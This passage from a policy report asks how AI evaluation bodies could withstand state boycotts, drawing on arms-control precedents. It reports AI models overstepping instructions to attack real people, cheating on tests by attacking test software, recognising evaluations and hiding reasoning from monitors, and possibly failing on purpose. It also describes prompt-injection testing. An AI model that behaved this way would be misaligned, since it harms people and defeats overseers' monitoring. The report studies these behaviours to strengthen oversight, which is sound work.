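None of the cases properly tests whether secure funding preserves recognition. The American boycott of the atomic energy agency ended after about five months. Unpaid contributions now limit what the chemical weapons organisation's staff can do, but this does not mean members have stopped accepting their work. More money would not have saved the Korean commission, whose teams lacked permission to travel.

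The departure of a wealthy member may encourage others to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that after Britain withdrew from the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017. They note that countries that leave later may be following the first or may simply share its complaints.

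Many states kept part of their relationship with a body they had attacked, and the best explanation is that the body was still useful to them. The EU still needs Codex standards for other products, and Russia still benefits from good laboratory grades. But a body can survive without being useful to its opponent. The team that blamed Assad's forces had nothing to offer him and still published four reports while he refused it entry. Usefulness also doesn't guarantee survival. China and North Korea wanted to keep the Korean commission in 1956 because it restrained the other side, but the other side expelled the inspectors largely because of that restraint.

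This explanation can become circular if the only evidence that a state values a body is that it has stayed. The evidence for Codex is better, because the EU and the United States jointly drew attention to the shortage of funding for its scientists even while fighting over ractopamine.

These cases support only a modest pattern. A body could outlast a boycott if the boycotter had no power to close it. It kept some of the boycotter's cooperation if it also provided something the boycotting state could keep using while rejecting a particular finding or decision.

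### Withdrawals since 1914

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas provide a wider check on this pattern. Using mainly news reports, they identified 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. About four-fifths were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. They counted 387 withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year, and found no recent increase. About half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. By some calculations, governments carried out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave.

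One interpretation is that withdrawal is mainly a bargaining tactic. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, and when they are losing power and expect to have less influence later. In 2018, for example, Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. The United States stayed after the threat won it lower costs.

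The United States' history with UNESCO suggests that reform can help bring a state back. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1983, left at the end of 1984 and returned in 2003. It cited UNESCO's budget cuts and changes in hiring, but it also wanted international support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly because it did not want China to shape global standards in its absence. Its third departure is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. Reform therefore mattered more at UNESCO than in the cases in the table, though the United States had other reasons to return each time.

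*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that other governments and market analysts may trust a state's commitments less after it withdraws from an international organisation. This could help explain why governments threaten to leave far more often than they actually leave.

Most organisations survive the loss of a member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals are generally linked to an organisation's collapse. Their later work adds that the risk rises when founding members leave, while losing an economically powerful state can sometimes help an organisation survive, because the remaining members find it easier to agree. They suggest that something similar happened at the World Health Organization, whose other members agreed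 a pandemic treaty after the United States announced its withdrawal, though the treaty may cover fewer countries as a result.

Research on institutional crises is also fairly encouraging. *Between Crisis and Revival* finds that regional organisations often emerge stronger from exits and threats to leave. In *Global Legitimacy Crises*, Sommerer, Agné and colleagues (2022) compare 32 international organisations over three decades and argue that a legitimacy crisis can spur action with good as well as bad consequences. They examine the World Trade Organization and the UN climate convention in more detail, and both had established members and staff to respond to criticism. A new body would have fewer established members and staff to do this.

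In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a handful of the 66 are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the country belongs to. One of the 66 is the UN University, which has no member states and published their paper. The United States did not propose to leave the UN itself, where it has a Security Council veto, or the World Bank, where it has the largest voting share. It apparently sees more value in organisations where it has formal power, which fits the pattern in the table and may explain why guaranteed seats appeal to great powers.

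But counting exits leaves out much of what a hostile state can do. The United States remains in the World Trade Organization while preventing its Appellate Body from hearing cases. None of the refusals in the table was a formal withdrawal, so knowing that about half of departing states come back is little help in predicting how long Russia will reject the findings on Syria.

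## How far the precedents apply to tests of commercial AI models

In July 2001 the United States ended six years of talks on an inspection system for biological weapons, so the inspectorate was never set up. This case is closer to AI than most of the older ones because many of the inspectors would have visited private drug and biotechnology companies, whereas the Red Cross visited prison camps and the Korean teams watched armies. An AI evaluation body would deal mainly with companies that sell products and want to protect their secrets.

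### The biological inspectors who never started work

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections to the treaty. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* describes the compromise text that the chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed in March 2001. Governments would declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme. Inspectors would visit some of them at random, make further visits to clarify doubtful declarations, and, in serious cases, investigate suspected violations. On ordinary visits they could not take samples, and the host government would control what they saw.

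The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text on 25 July 2001 and said that no amendment could rescue it. In his statement, reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats, because the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. He also argued that visits could expose research on defences against germ weapons. They could expose trade secrets too, since a plant's capacity shows how much its owner expects to sell, and the arrangement of its equipment may explain why it is efficient. A company that used its right to hide such things might look guilty, and it would lose business before it could disprove a false allegation.

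Drug companies had reason to worry about inspections. In 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana, and the State Department's poor handling left the industry warier of foreign inspectors. *Biological Weapons Convention*, by Gillian Woollett of the American drug industry's association and her co-authors, cites a 1999 law in which Congress recognised that a single strain of bacteria could represent much of a company's investment. Losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

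Rosenberg, who supported the protocol, thought that officials were using the companies' concerns to cover their own objections. Other countries had carried out 12 trial visits, and all concluded that inspectors could protect confidential information. Most of those governments wanted a protocol, so they may have been inclined to find that it would work. But Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that chemical weapons inspections had adequately protected company secrets. European drug companies, some of them parts of the same multinationals as the American ones, had cooperated with their governments on the protocol. The United States had also insisted on some of the limits that weakened the inspections, including the ban on samples.

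Kenneth Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the talks would have failed anyway. They required consensus, but Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and Iran would not accept a protocol that left Western export controls unchanged. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan asked to set Tóth's text aside and return to the earlier draft, with all its unresolved disputes.

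Ward had an interest in spreading the blame, and other evidence makes the outcome less certain than he suggests. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that just before Mahley's statement some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, had spoken in favour of concluding the negotiations. Some diplomats suspected that a few of these countries had endorsed the text only because they expected the United States to block it. Commercial secrecy probably strengthened the American refusal but was not enough to cause it, since the government also had military secrets to protect and doubted that inspections would work.

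Some negotiators wanted to adopt the protocol without the United States. According to NTI, an American research organisation on weapons of mass destruction, Tóth decided that this made no sense when the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. In 2004, industry experts working with CSIS proposed trial inspections that would protect company secrets. But *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) shows that governments were still discussing how to strengthen the convention in November 2026. The founders of an AI body would face the same choice as Tóth if the United States or China stayed out, and the remaining countries would have a smaller share of the AI industry than the protocol's remaining countries had of the biotechnology industry.

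### Trade secrets in a model

Mahley's strongest objection applies much less to AI. Belfield (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024) expected that governance of frontier models could focus on five to ten companies, because training such a model takes so much computing power. An inspectorate could hardly overlook one of these companies, though it might overlook one of ten thousand laboratories. Belfield acknowledges that cheaper training methods would weaken this advantage.

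The objection about secrets is stronger. A thief who takes a bacterial strain still lacks the company's factory and know-how, whereas one who copies a closed model's parameters has almost the whole product. But an evaluator can send the model questions and read the answers while the parameters stay on the developer's computers. The developer gives away more if it also shows the model's private reasoning or explains how it trained the model.

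Researchers have looked for ways to check more while revealing less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would record what AI chips are doing and analyse the records confidentially. It also suggests small computing centres that rival states would secure together, where each could check that nobody was stealing data or falsifying results. Much of this equipment has not yet been built or has not been tested against a determined cheat. Interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner, but Baker and colleagues think it unclear how well they would work.

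The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful precedent than the biological protocol. It covers many commercial plants, and the chemical industry helped to write its rules on confidentiality. Rosenberg also points out that American drug manufacturers routinely admit inspectors from countries that import their medicines, because they want to sell there. This supports Emmanuel Macron's idea of making access to markets conditional on safety commitments. An importing country can ask to inspect a factory even if the American government has not joined an international body, though Washington could forbid the visit, as it has restricted foreigners' access to models.

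### Who may read the results

An AI evaluator that reported in confidence, as the Red Cross normally does, might find companies more willing to cooperate, but it would fail their customers. If it discovered that an AI agent would follow a hidden instruction in an email to transfer money, and told only the developer, a bank might install the agent without knowing about the flaw.

Publication can also do harm. A mistaken finding that a model is dangerous could lose its developer a large contract before anyone repeats the test. But if findings about a publicly traded company are kept confidential, anyone who sees them early could profit by trading its shares. The Red Cross precedent is therefore weak for finished results, though it remains useful while a developer is repairing a fault.

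Tiered disclosure is a possible compromise. The developer would receive the full test record, governments would receive enough to judge the danger, and the public would learn which version the evaluator had tested, how, and with what result. A publication deadline would prevent the developer from delaying the repair indefinitely.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already works partly in this way. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute shares its findings with developers so they can strengthen a model before release. It can also publish findings that reflect badly on a developer, as it did on 4 August 2026, when it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK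 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's assessment and an independent report by the institute were published on the same day in October, so readers could compare the tested company's account with the tester's.

The difficult part of a tiered system is deciding what governments may see. If an evaluator finds a way round an American model's safeguards, a full report to every member state would give Chinese officials a working method of attack before the company had fixed the fault. Iran has a similar fear about the atomic energy agency's reports. A rule that only the developer and its home government see the details until the repair is finished would reduce the danger. But other members would have to take the finding on trust until then, and a state boycotting the body could easily accuse the evaluators of hiding something.

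### Results that grow old

Belfield assumed in 2024 that a leading company would train a frontier model only once or twice a year. Developers now also change models substantially between major releases. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes AISI's hacking tests on two simulated networks, one of which, Cooling Tower, no model had completed. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a newer version of the model completed it in three of ten attempts. An April report that Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower would have been out of date about a month later.

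This weakens product certificates as a precedent. AISI estimated in May that models' performance on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace lasted for the five years that a Common Criteria certificate stays listed, which nobody can assume, performance would double nearly 13 times. The rule that a certificate covers only one exact version of a product would still stop a company from advertising an old result for a new model, but it would not show buyers whether the new model was safe.

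Even a test before release may cover a different version from the one released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one it released. METR's results could still serve as a warning about what the company had in its laboratory, but they did not apply exactly to the model customers got.

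The test-ban monitors are a better precedent here because they collect data continuously and do not issue a certificate. Their stations are always on, but an AI evaluator needs access to each new version, so a boycott would do damage faster than in the nuclear case. The atomic energy agency's estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile in June 2025 is still a useful starting point for inspectors because uranium does not become more enriched on its own, but a test of that month's best AI model reveals little about the models people use in December 2026.

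### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a soil sample, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness.

AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. The underlying study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

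A model can consider the possibility of a test and then carry on as usual, so the 96 per cent figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic has tried to measure how often suspicion affects a decision, using an investigator that examines the model's internal activity and an AI judge that scores the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a writer who uses the name cheema, reports that suspicion appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether the change made the model look safer or more dangerous.

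This weakens the main safeguard of the chemical weapons laboratories, which is that independent repetition exposes errors. Suppose a model leaks private data in 10 per cent of tasks when it thinks they are real and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, an evaluator will see leaks in about 1.4 per cent of tasks. A laboratory repeating the test in another country will get about the same figure, and both will seriously underestimate the danger. If a third laboratory designs more realistic tasks and the model suspects only half of them, that laboratory will see leaks in 5.5 per cent. All three have reported honestly, yet a government that dislikes the higher figure can point out that the other two laboratories found a much lower one.

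Evaluators are trying to make it harder for models to recognise tests. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the setting in which people would use a model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell such a test from real work. In its guide, the evaluation network advises testers to report any suspicion a model expresses that it is being tested, and warns that a model may notice a test without saying so.

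A claim that a model thought it was in a simulation does not always excuse what it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. A developer under pressure from a foreign evaluator would have a strong incentive to argue that it is not.

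A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when an evaluator shows that the model can do something. If a model completes a difficult attack, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the network. A low score is less reliable because a model might in principle fail on purpose, and results about how a model tends to behave are the least reliable.

### The same model in two laboratories

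Chemical inspectors have to divide a small sample and account for every portion, whereas a model's parameters are a file that can be copied. Two laboratories can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing hashes, which are calculated from the file's contents. The chemical weapons precedent therefore works better for open-weight models than for chemicals, since a sceptical state can obtain its own copy without asking the evaluator for a share. It works much less well for closed models, because an American company is unlikely to send its parameters to a laboratory in China, or a Chinese company to one in the United States.

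Evaluators who test the same model file may still get different results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists many other conditions that evaluators should record, including the wording of the instructions, the amount of reasoning the model may do, the safeguards and the number of attempts. Some providers compress the model's parameters to save money or limit how much text it can read, so the same model may be noticeably less capable on one service than on another. Answers can vary even on the setting meant to remove chance, because of the way providers process requests in groups. One of the technical problems Baker and colleagues examine is how to reproduce a model's output exactly.

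The network does not say how far each condition can move a score, but individual tests give some idea:

- **Instructions:** GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics when the American institute left out the developer's own instructions.
- **Computing budget:** AISI limited its standard cyber tests in May to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It has allowed up to 100 million in experiments and concluded that the lower limit understates what recent models can do.
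- **Cheating:** AISI watched five models for forbidden shortcuts such as looking up answers online or attacking the test software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, out of 475 runs each.

If every one of GPT-5.4's detected attempts to cheat had succeeded on a task it would otherwise have failed, a laboratory that did not notice the cheating would have scored it 14 percentage points too high. The true effect was probably smaller because some attempts must have failed, although UK AISI warns that its monitor may have missed others. One task in that research was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into UK AISI's systems. A laboratory that set the task up correctly would not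 have seen this behaviour.

Chance alone can also make two laboratories' results appear to contradict each other. In July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 per cent, another laboratory making ten attempts under identical conditions would have about a 35 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Beijing could then announce that the British and American result had failed to replicate, even though both laboratories had done their work properly. If each laboratory made 100 attempts, they would be very unlikely to disagree about whether the model could complete the attack.

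### What rivals could measure together

Rival governments could agree on a measurement more easily if it did not depend on their values. Baker and colleagues make a related distinction between checking a score and deciding whether a rule about that score would reduce the danger. Laboratories can check the score, but deciding whether the rule would work requires a separate argument about policy.

| Test | What rival laboratories could share | What they would still dispute |
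|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a practice network | Success rates under fixed conditions | How closely the network resembles a real one |
| Following an attacker's hidden instructions | How often the agent obeyed | Which safeguards to include |
| Mathematics and programming | Correct answers | How much weight each subject deserves |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | Perhaps a total score | Who may see the questions |
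| Refusing a harmful request | The model's answers | Which requests it ought to refuse |
| Repeating political propaganda | The model's answers | What counts as propaganda |

Rivals cannot always share test questions, even when the answers are objective. On the biological test, American and Chinese experts might agree completely on which answers were right and still refuse to exchange the questions, because a good set could guide a weapon-maker or reveal what a government's specialists worry about.

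Repeating the last two tests in the table would settle very little. Canada's institute judged Cantonese answers by the customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, but another evaluator could have applied the customs of Guangzhou just as carefully and reached a different score. The ractopamine dispute is a good precedent, since European governments objected to the farming method as well as the risk. If an AI body combined its results on hacking and political opinions in a single safety grade, a hostile government would have an easy reason to reject both.

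The measurements that rivals could most easily share are mostly of capability, which is also the main focus of the evaluation network's guide. They don't cover how a model tends to behave when it has a choice, and the Mythos 5 incident was a failure of that kind. A body that avoided every contested subject might keep its members but miss the most important faults.

### Dependence on the companies

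AISI does not approve or ban models, and it depends on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to let it test their systems early. The British government pays for the institute, so the companies' influence comes mainly from their control over access. They can withhold the next model, choose which version to provide, or allow too little time for a thorough test.

Companies often pay for tests of their own products. Under the Common Criteria, they pay the laboratories, but the national certifier can refuse the certificate. Inspectors who visit American drug factories have even more power, because they act for authorities that can keep a medicine off the market. Most AI evaluators can neither refuse a certificate nor keep a product off the market. Public funding would protect an international body from companies that threatened to stop paying, but companies could still stop answering its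 requests.

Companies do not necessarily punish an evaluator for reporting problems. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5.2 before release, months after the institute published its account of Mythos 5's attacks. But Anthropic could expect criticism if it excluded a government institute that had just found a serious problem. It might have treated a less well-known body, without the backing of a government it needed to please, differently.

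If an evaluator tests a closed model on the developer's own computers, the developer could record the secret tasks and use them to train its next model, unless it agreed not to and let somebody check. The developer's staff may also be the only people who can explain a strange result, but those the evaluator hires will bring some loyalty to the developer with them. Dag Hammarskjöld's warning about officials on short loan from their governments also applies to engineers on leave from a laboratory, who may want their old jobs back.

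Open weights remove most of the developer's control, but the evaluator then needs powerful computers. Many countries would have to rent them from a cloud company or accept them as a gift, and several of the largest cloud companies also sell AI models.

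## Designing an AI evaluation body that can withstand a boycott

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several kinds of international institution that would test frontier models or check how governments oversee them. The proposals differ greatly in how much of each institution would survive if the United States, China or both stayed out.

### What each proposal would lose

A universal UN body could start without the United States or China. The scientific panel began work even though the United States voted against it, and an evaluation body could also hire staff and write tests with other members' money. A Chinese boycott would hurt it less than an American one as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights. If both countries boycotted it, it could do little more than test open-weight models and train evaluators from poorer countries.

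UN agencies can adopt a text even when some member states object. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, although Russia, Iran and others strongly opposed parts of the approach. The United States was only an observer at the time. But adopting a recommendation is a much smaller commitment for a government than handing over a model.

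Belfield would build an International AI Agency out of the national institutes that already test models together. The institutes would first compare methods, then agree on common safeguards, check that companies keep to them and eventually audit data centres. Belfield expects this to be an agency of American allies without China, because of the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at American-led controls on chip exports, and Western fear of Chinese espionage. To encourage states to take part, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency found compliant. They could reassess an excluded state if it changed its behaviour.

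This agency could survive a Chinese boycott, since its founders expect one. But Beijing would hardly consider it neutral if its findings decided whether China could buy chips. Belfield answers that the existing controls give China no way to regain access, so a conditional ban would be an improvement. Without the United States, the agency would lose access to most closed frontier models and much of its power over chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control essential steps in chipmaking, but they joined the controls partly to stay close to Washington. If both China and the United States boycotted the agency, those four would probably not withhold chips from them on its behalf.

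*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would start with the two rivals, the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would mainly restrict the training of new models, and testing is a small part of it. A council, at first made up of only these two countries, would appoint the head of a technical body, and each country could veto that body's decisions. The body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered.

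Under this rule, neither government could complain that the other saw more, but the rule would also expose secrets. If the technical body found a way around an American model's safeguards, China would apparently receive the method. Such unfiltered sharing is hard to reconcile with the draft's article on model tests, which provides for summaries and the protection of sensitive information.

The vetoes recreate the parity problem that stopped inspections in Korea. Inspecting a suspected site would need the consent of the whole council, so Washington could block an inspection in Texas and Beijing could block one in Shanghai. The draft avoids some deadlocks by letting the head of the technical body change certain limits for 30 days in an emergency. The agreement could survive a boycott by most countries other than the United States and China, but Scher and colleagues write that no agreement would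 be viable without both of them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulators rather than test models or companies. Members would refuse to import products that contained AI from uncertified countries. The idea comes from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground an aircraft, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards. China and the European Union have related rules.

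Certifying regulators would keep foreign inspectors away from companies' secrets, because each country's own officials would deal with its developers. A state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. Members could in principle refuse products built with Chinese AI if China stayed out, but if the United States stayed out, many could not afford to refuse American AI. Trager and colleagues suggest strengthening the system by certifying only states that write the import ban into their own law, but they acknowledge that if a key market then left, others could follow. If both powers stayed out, the ban would cover most of the frontier models that members wanted to buy, and probably few members would enforce it.

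*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a smaller role for governments. Developers and independent evaluators would join one organisation, which would assign evaluators to models so that developers could not pick lenient evaluators. Developers with a conflict of interest could be members but could not take an active part in making decisions or writing standards.

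A government could not weaken this consortium by resigning, because governments would not need to be members. But it could forbid its companies to cooperate, as Washington did with its request about Britain in September 2026, and the consortium would have no minister to lobby for it. Fees would make the consortium dependent on developers, and governments could threaten to cut subsidies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave its funding open but think the formula used by CERN, the European physics laboratory, might work. CERN's member states pay according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Large contributors have sometimes sought more influence, mostly without success.

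Linked national laboratories would lose the least from a boycott. The existing network could develop into such a system if its members agreed to use common protocols, check one another's competence and publish comparable results. If the American institute left, the British, Japanese and Singaporean ones would still have their staff and computers. Even without the United States and China, the remaining laboratories could test open-weight models. But each result would come from a particular government, and Beijing could dismiss a British score as easily as an American one. Countries without laboratories would also have to rely on countries that had them.

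### Everyone first, or a club first

The best reason to include every country from the start is that founders write rules that latecomers have to accept. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and most of the 118 are in the global South. A government that had no say in the tests can easily object to them when its companies fail, and may prefer to support another organisation.

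Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare 15 AI institutions and agreements. Some admit only states that share certain values, while others are open to any sovereign state. They argue that China designed WAICO to appeal to countries that would rather join without a test of their values. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the team judged WAICO by China's plans, before any state had signed its founding agreement. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of what WAICO offers than of how it will behave.

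Opening membership to every state does not guarantee that all will join, as the American vote against the UN panel's members showed. Negotiations among all states also give every opponent a chance to delay, while AI models change within months. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation whose only membership requirement is sovereignty may agree on very little.

Supporters of a club can point to speed and bargaining power. Trager and colleagues think a small group may be the only way to reach agreement soon. Once it exists, it weakens a holdout government's threat to block wider talks, because the others can go ahead without that government. A small group can also begin with modest tasks. Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and almost every country has since joined the agency.

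That example is weaker than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union both helped to design the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An evaluation body without China would be judging Chinese models by rules that China had no part in writing. Its members might also become protective of their seats and make it hard for others to join later, as the IAEA's members did when they failed to bring an agreed enlargement of its Board into force.

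*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise for the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Countries with advanced AI industries would discuss the most capable systems in a core track, and leading companies could attend as observers. The criteria for joining this track would admit both the United States and China. A wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public. An evaluation body built this way would leave out countries that face the dangers of frontier models but don't build any.

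Competence would be a better entry test than shared values or a large AI industry. Any laboratory that passed a proficiency test could run evaluations, whatever its government's politics. Members without a laboratory could still write tasks, check answers and use the results, and the body could help them build their own. Of the 15 arrangements that Guey and colleagues coded, only the OECD's AI principles selected members by capability, so this approach has little precedent in AI.

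### Rules for a body that expects refusals

Linked laboratories with a small common office could open to every state at once without waiting for every state to join. The precedents suggest five rules for them:

- A laboratory may take part even if its government has not joined.
- All laboratories take the same proficiency tests.
- No state or bloc can stop a test on a model the body can already obtain, or block publication of the result.
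- No state pays more than a tenth of the budget.
- The body reports scores separately from any judgement about whether a model is safe enough.

The funding limit would make the body smaller, since the richest members could easily pay more, but no single member's departure could then close it. Trager and colleagues also suggest copying the atomic energy agency's guaranteed seats for the most advanced states. Such seats could give Washington and Beijing a reason to join, as long as they carried no veto. During a boycott, the body could leave a seat empty instead of giving it to a rival.

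These rules would protect the body's ability to work with whatever access it had, but they could not force a company to hand over a closed model.

### An invented case: two laboratories, one model

In a hypothetical case, an evaluation body has 60 member states and follows the five rules. A bloc of other states boycotts the body because a rival power sits on its board. A company in that bloc publishes the parameters of a new model, and foreign banks want to use the model as an agent to handle customers' email.

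The body tests whether the agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the messages. A custodian in a third country looks after the body's bank of 20,000 tasks. The agent passes a task if it does the work and ignores the attacker. The custodian draws 500 tasks at random for the body's laboratory, where the agent passes 410, or 82 per cent. The bloc's own laboratory wants to help the company sell abroad, so it asks for a separate random draw of 500 and runs the same protocol. The agent passes 395 of these, or 79 per cent.

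Two honest laboratories would seldom get exactly the same score, because each drew different tasks. The standard error of the difference measures how large a gap chance typically produces. For pass rates p₁ and p₂ on n tasks each, it is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]. Here that gives:

√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.79 × 0.21/500) ≈ 0.025

The gap of 0.03 is about 1.2 standard errors. If the agent's true pass rate were the same in both laboratories, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly a quarter of the time, so the scores give no reason to suspect either laboratory.

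If the bloc's laboratory had reported 70 per cent, the standard error would be:

√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.70 × 0.30/500) ≈ 0.027

The gap of 0.12 would then be about 4.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100,000 comparisons. This would not prove that anyone had cheated, but the laboratories could look for the cause by exchanging tasks. If the bloc's laboratory scored about 82 per cent on the body's tasks, the two draws must have differed in difficulty, and the custodian would have to explain why. If it still scored about 70, the laboratories were running the agent differently, and they could compare their tools, instructions and computing budgets.

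The calculation assumes the two draws are independent. If both laboratories had used the same 500 tasks, luck in the choice of tasks would have affected both results equally, and even a smaller gap would have been suspicious.

With a closed model, the comparison would be much harder to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names three difficulties: ensuring the evaluator tests the right model, keeping both sides' secrets, and having a test that works. Some AI chips can create a sealed environment that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. This environment could also help confirm that the model under test is the one the company deploys. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-equipped state, which is what a boycotting government would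 fear.

### Why two matching scores can both mislead

In the invented case, suppose nine-tenths of the task bank is in English and the rest is in Kiswahili. The agent passes 85 per cent of the English tasks and 45 per cent of the Kiswahili ones, so its overall average is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 45 = 81 per cent. The two laboratories got 82 and 79, so both measured that average accurately. But a bank in Mombasa whose customers write in Kiswahili should expect the agent to obey an attacker, or fail in some other way, more than half the time.

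The standard error describes only how far a draw of 500 tasks may differ from the other tasks in the bank, not how far the bank differs from real use. More tasks from the same source would bring both scores closer to 81 and make the misleading result look more certain. The same would happen if both laboratories used a faulty scoring rule, or if the agent recognised the tasks as a test in both places.

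The body could reduce the problem by publishing separate scores for each language and by asking several laboratories, including the boycotting bloc's, to write their own tasks. If an agent did well on the body's tasks but badly on a South African laboratory's, readers would see a disagreement that an average would have hidden. These steps would not correct a mistake that every task author made, such as failing to imagine a new kind of attack.

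### Publication and rejection

The body sends its findings to the company and the bloc's governments and gives them 30 days to reply. It then publishes the exact model version, the protocol, the scores with their margins of error, and the replies in full. It keeps most of the tasks secret.

Publication could fail if the bloc forbade its laboratory to release the 79 per cent result. The body would then have only its own score, and should ask a laboratory in a third country to repeat the test. If the body's rules had required the bloc's agreement, the bloc could have blocked the finding by not replying. The secrecy of the tasks is another weak point. The custodian could let a few auditors read them, including some from the bloc, but each new reader would make a leak more likely.

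The bloc's foreign ministry rejects the report and calls the body a tool of its rival. The ministry will struggle to argue that the body deliberately marked the agent down, because the bloc's own laboratory gave the agent a slightly lower score than the body did. It could argue more plausibly that the tasks suit the rival's models. Two scores for one agent can't settle that, so the body would have to test the rival's models on the same tasks, and then test all the models on tasks the bloc has written.

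The ministry may not want an answer, because its real objection is to the rival's seat. It could order its laboratory to stop cooperating, which would deprive the body of a useful check. Or it could tell the country's companies to stop publishing their models' parameters, which would do more damage because the body would lose free access to later models.

### Buyers and regulators in third countries

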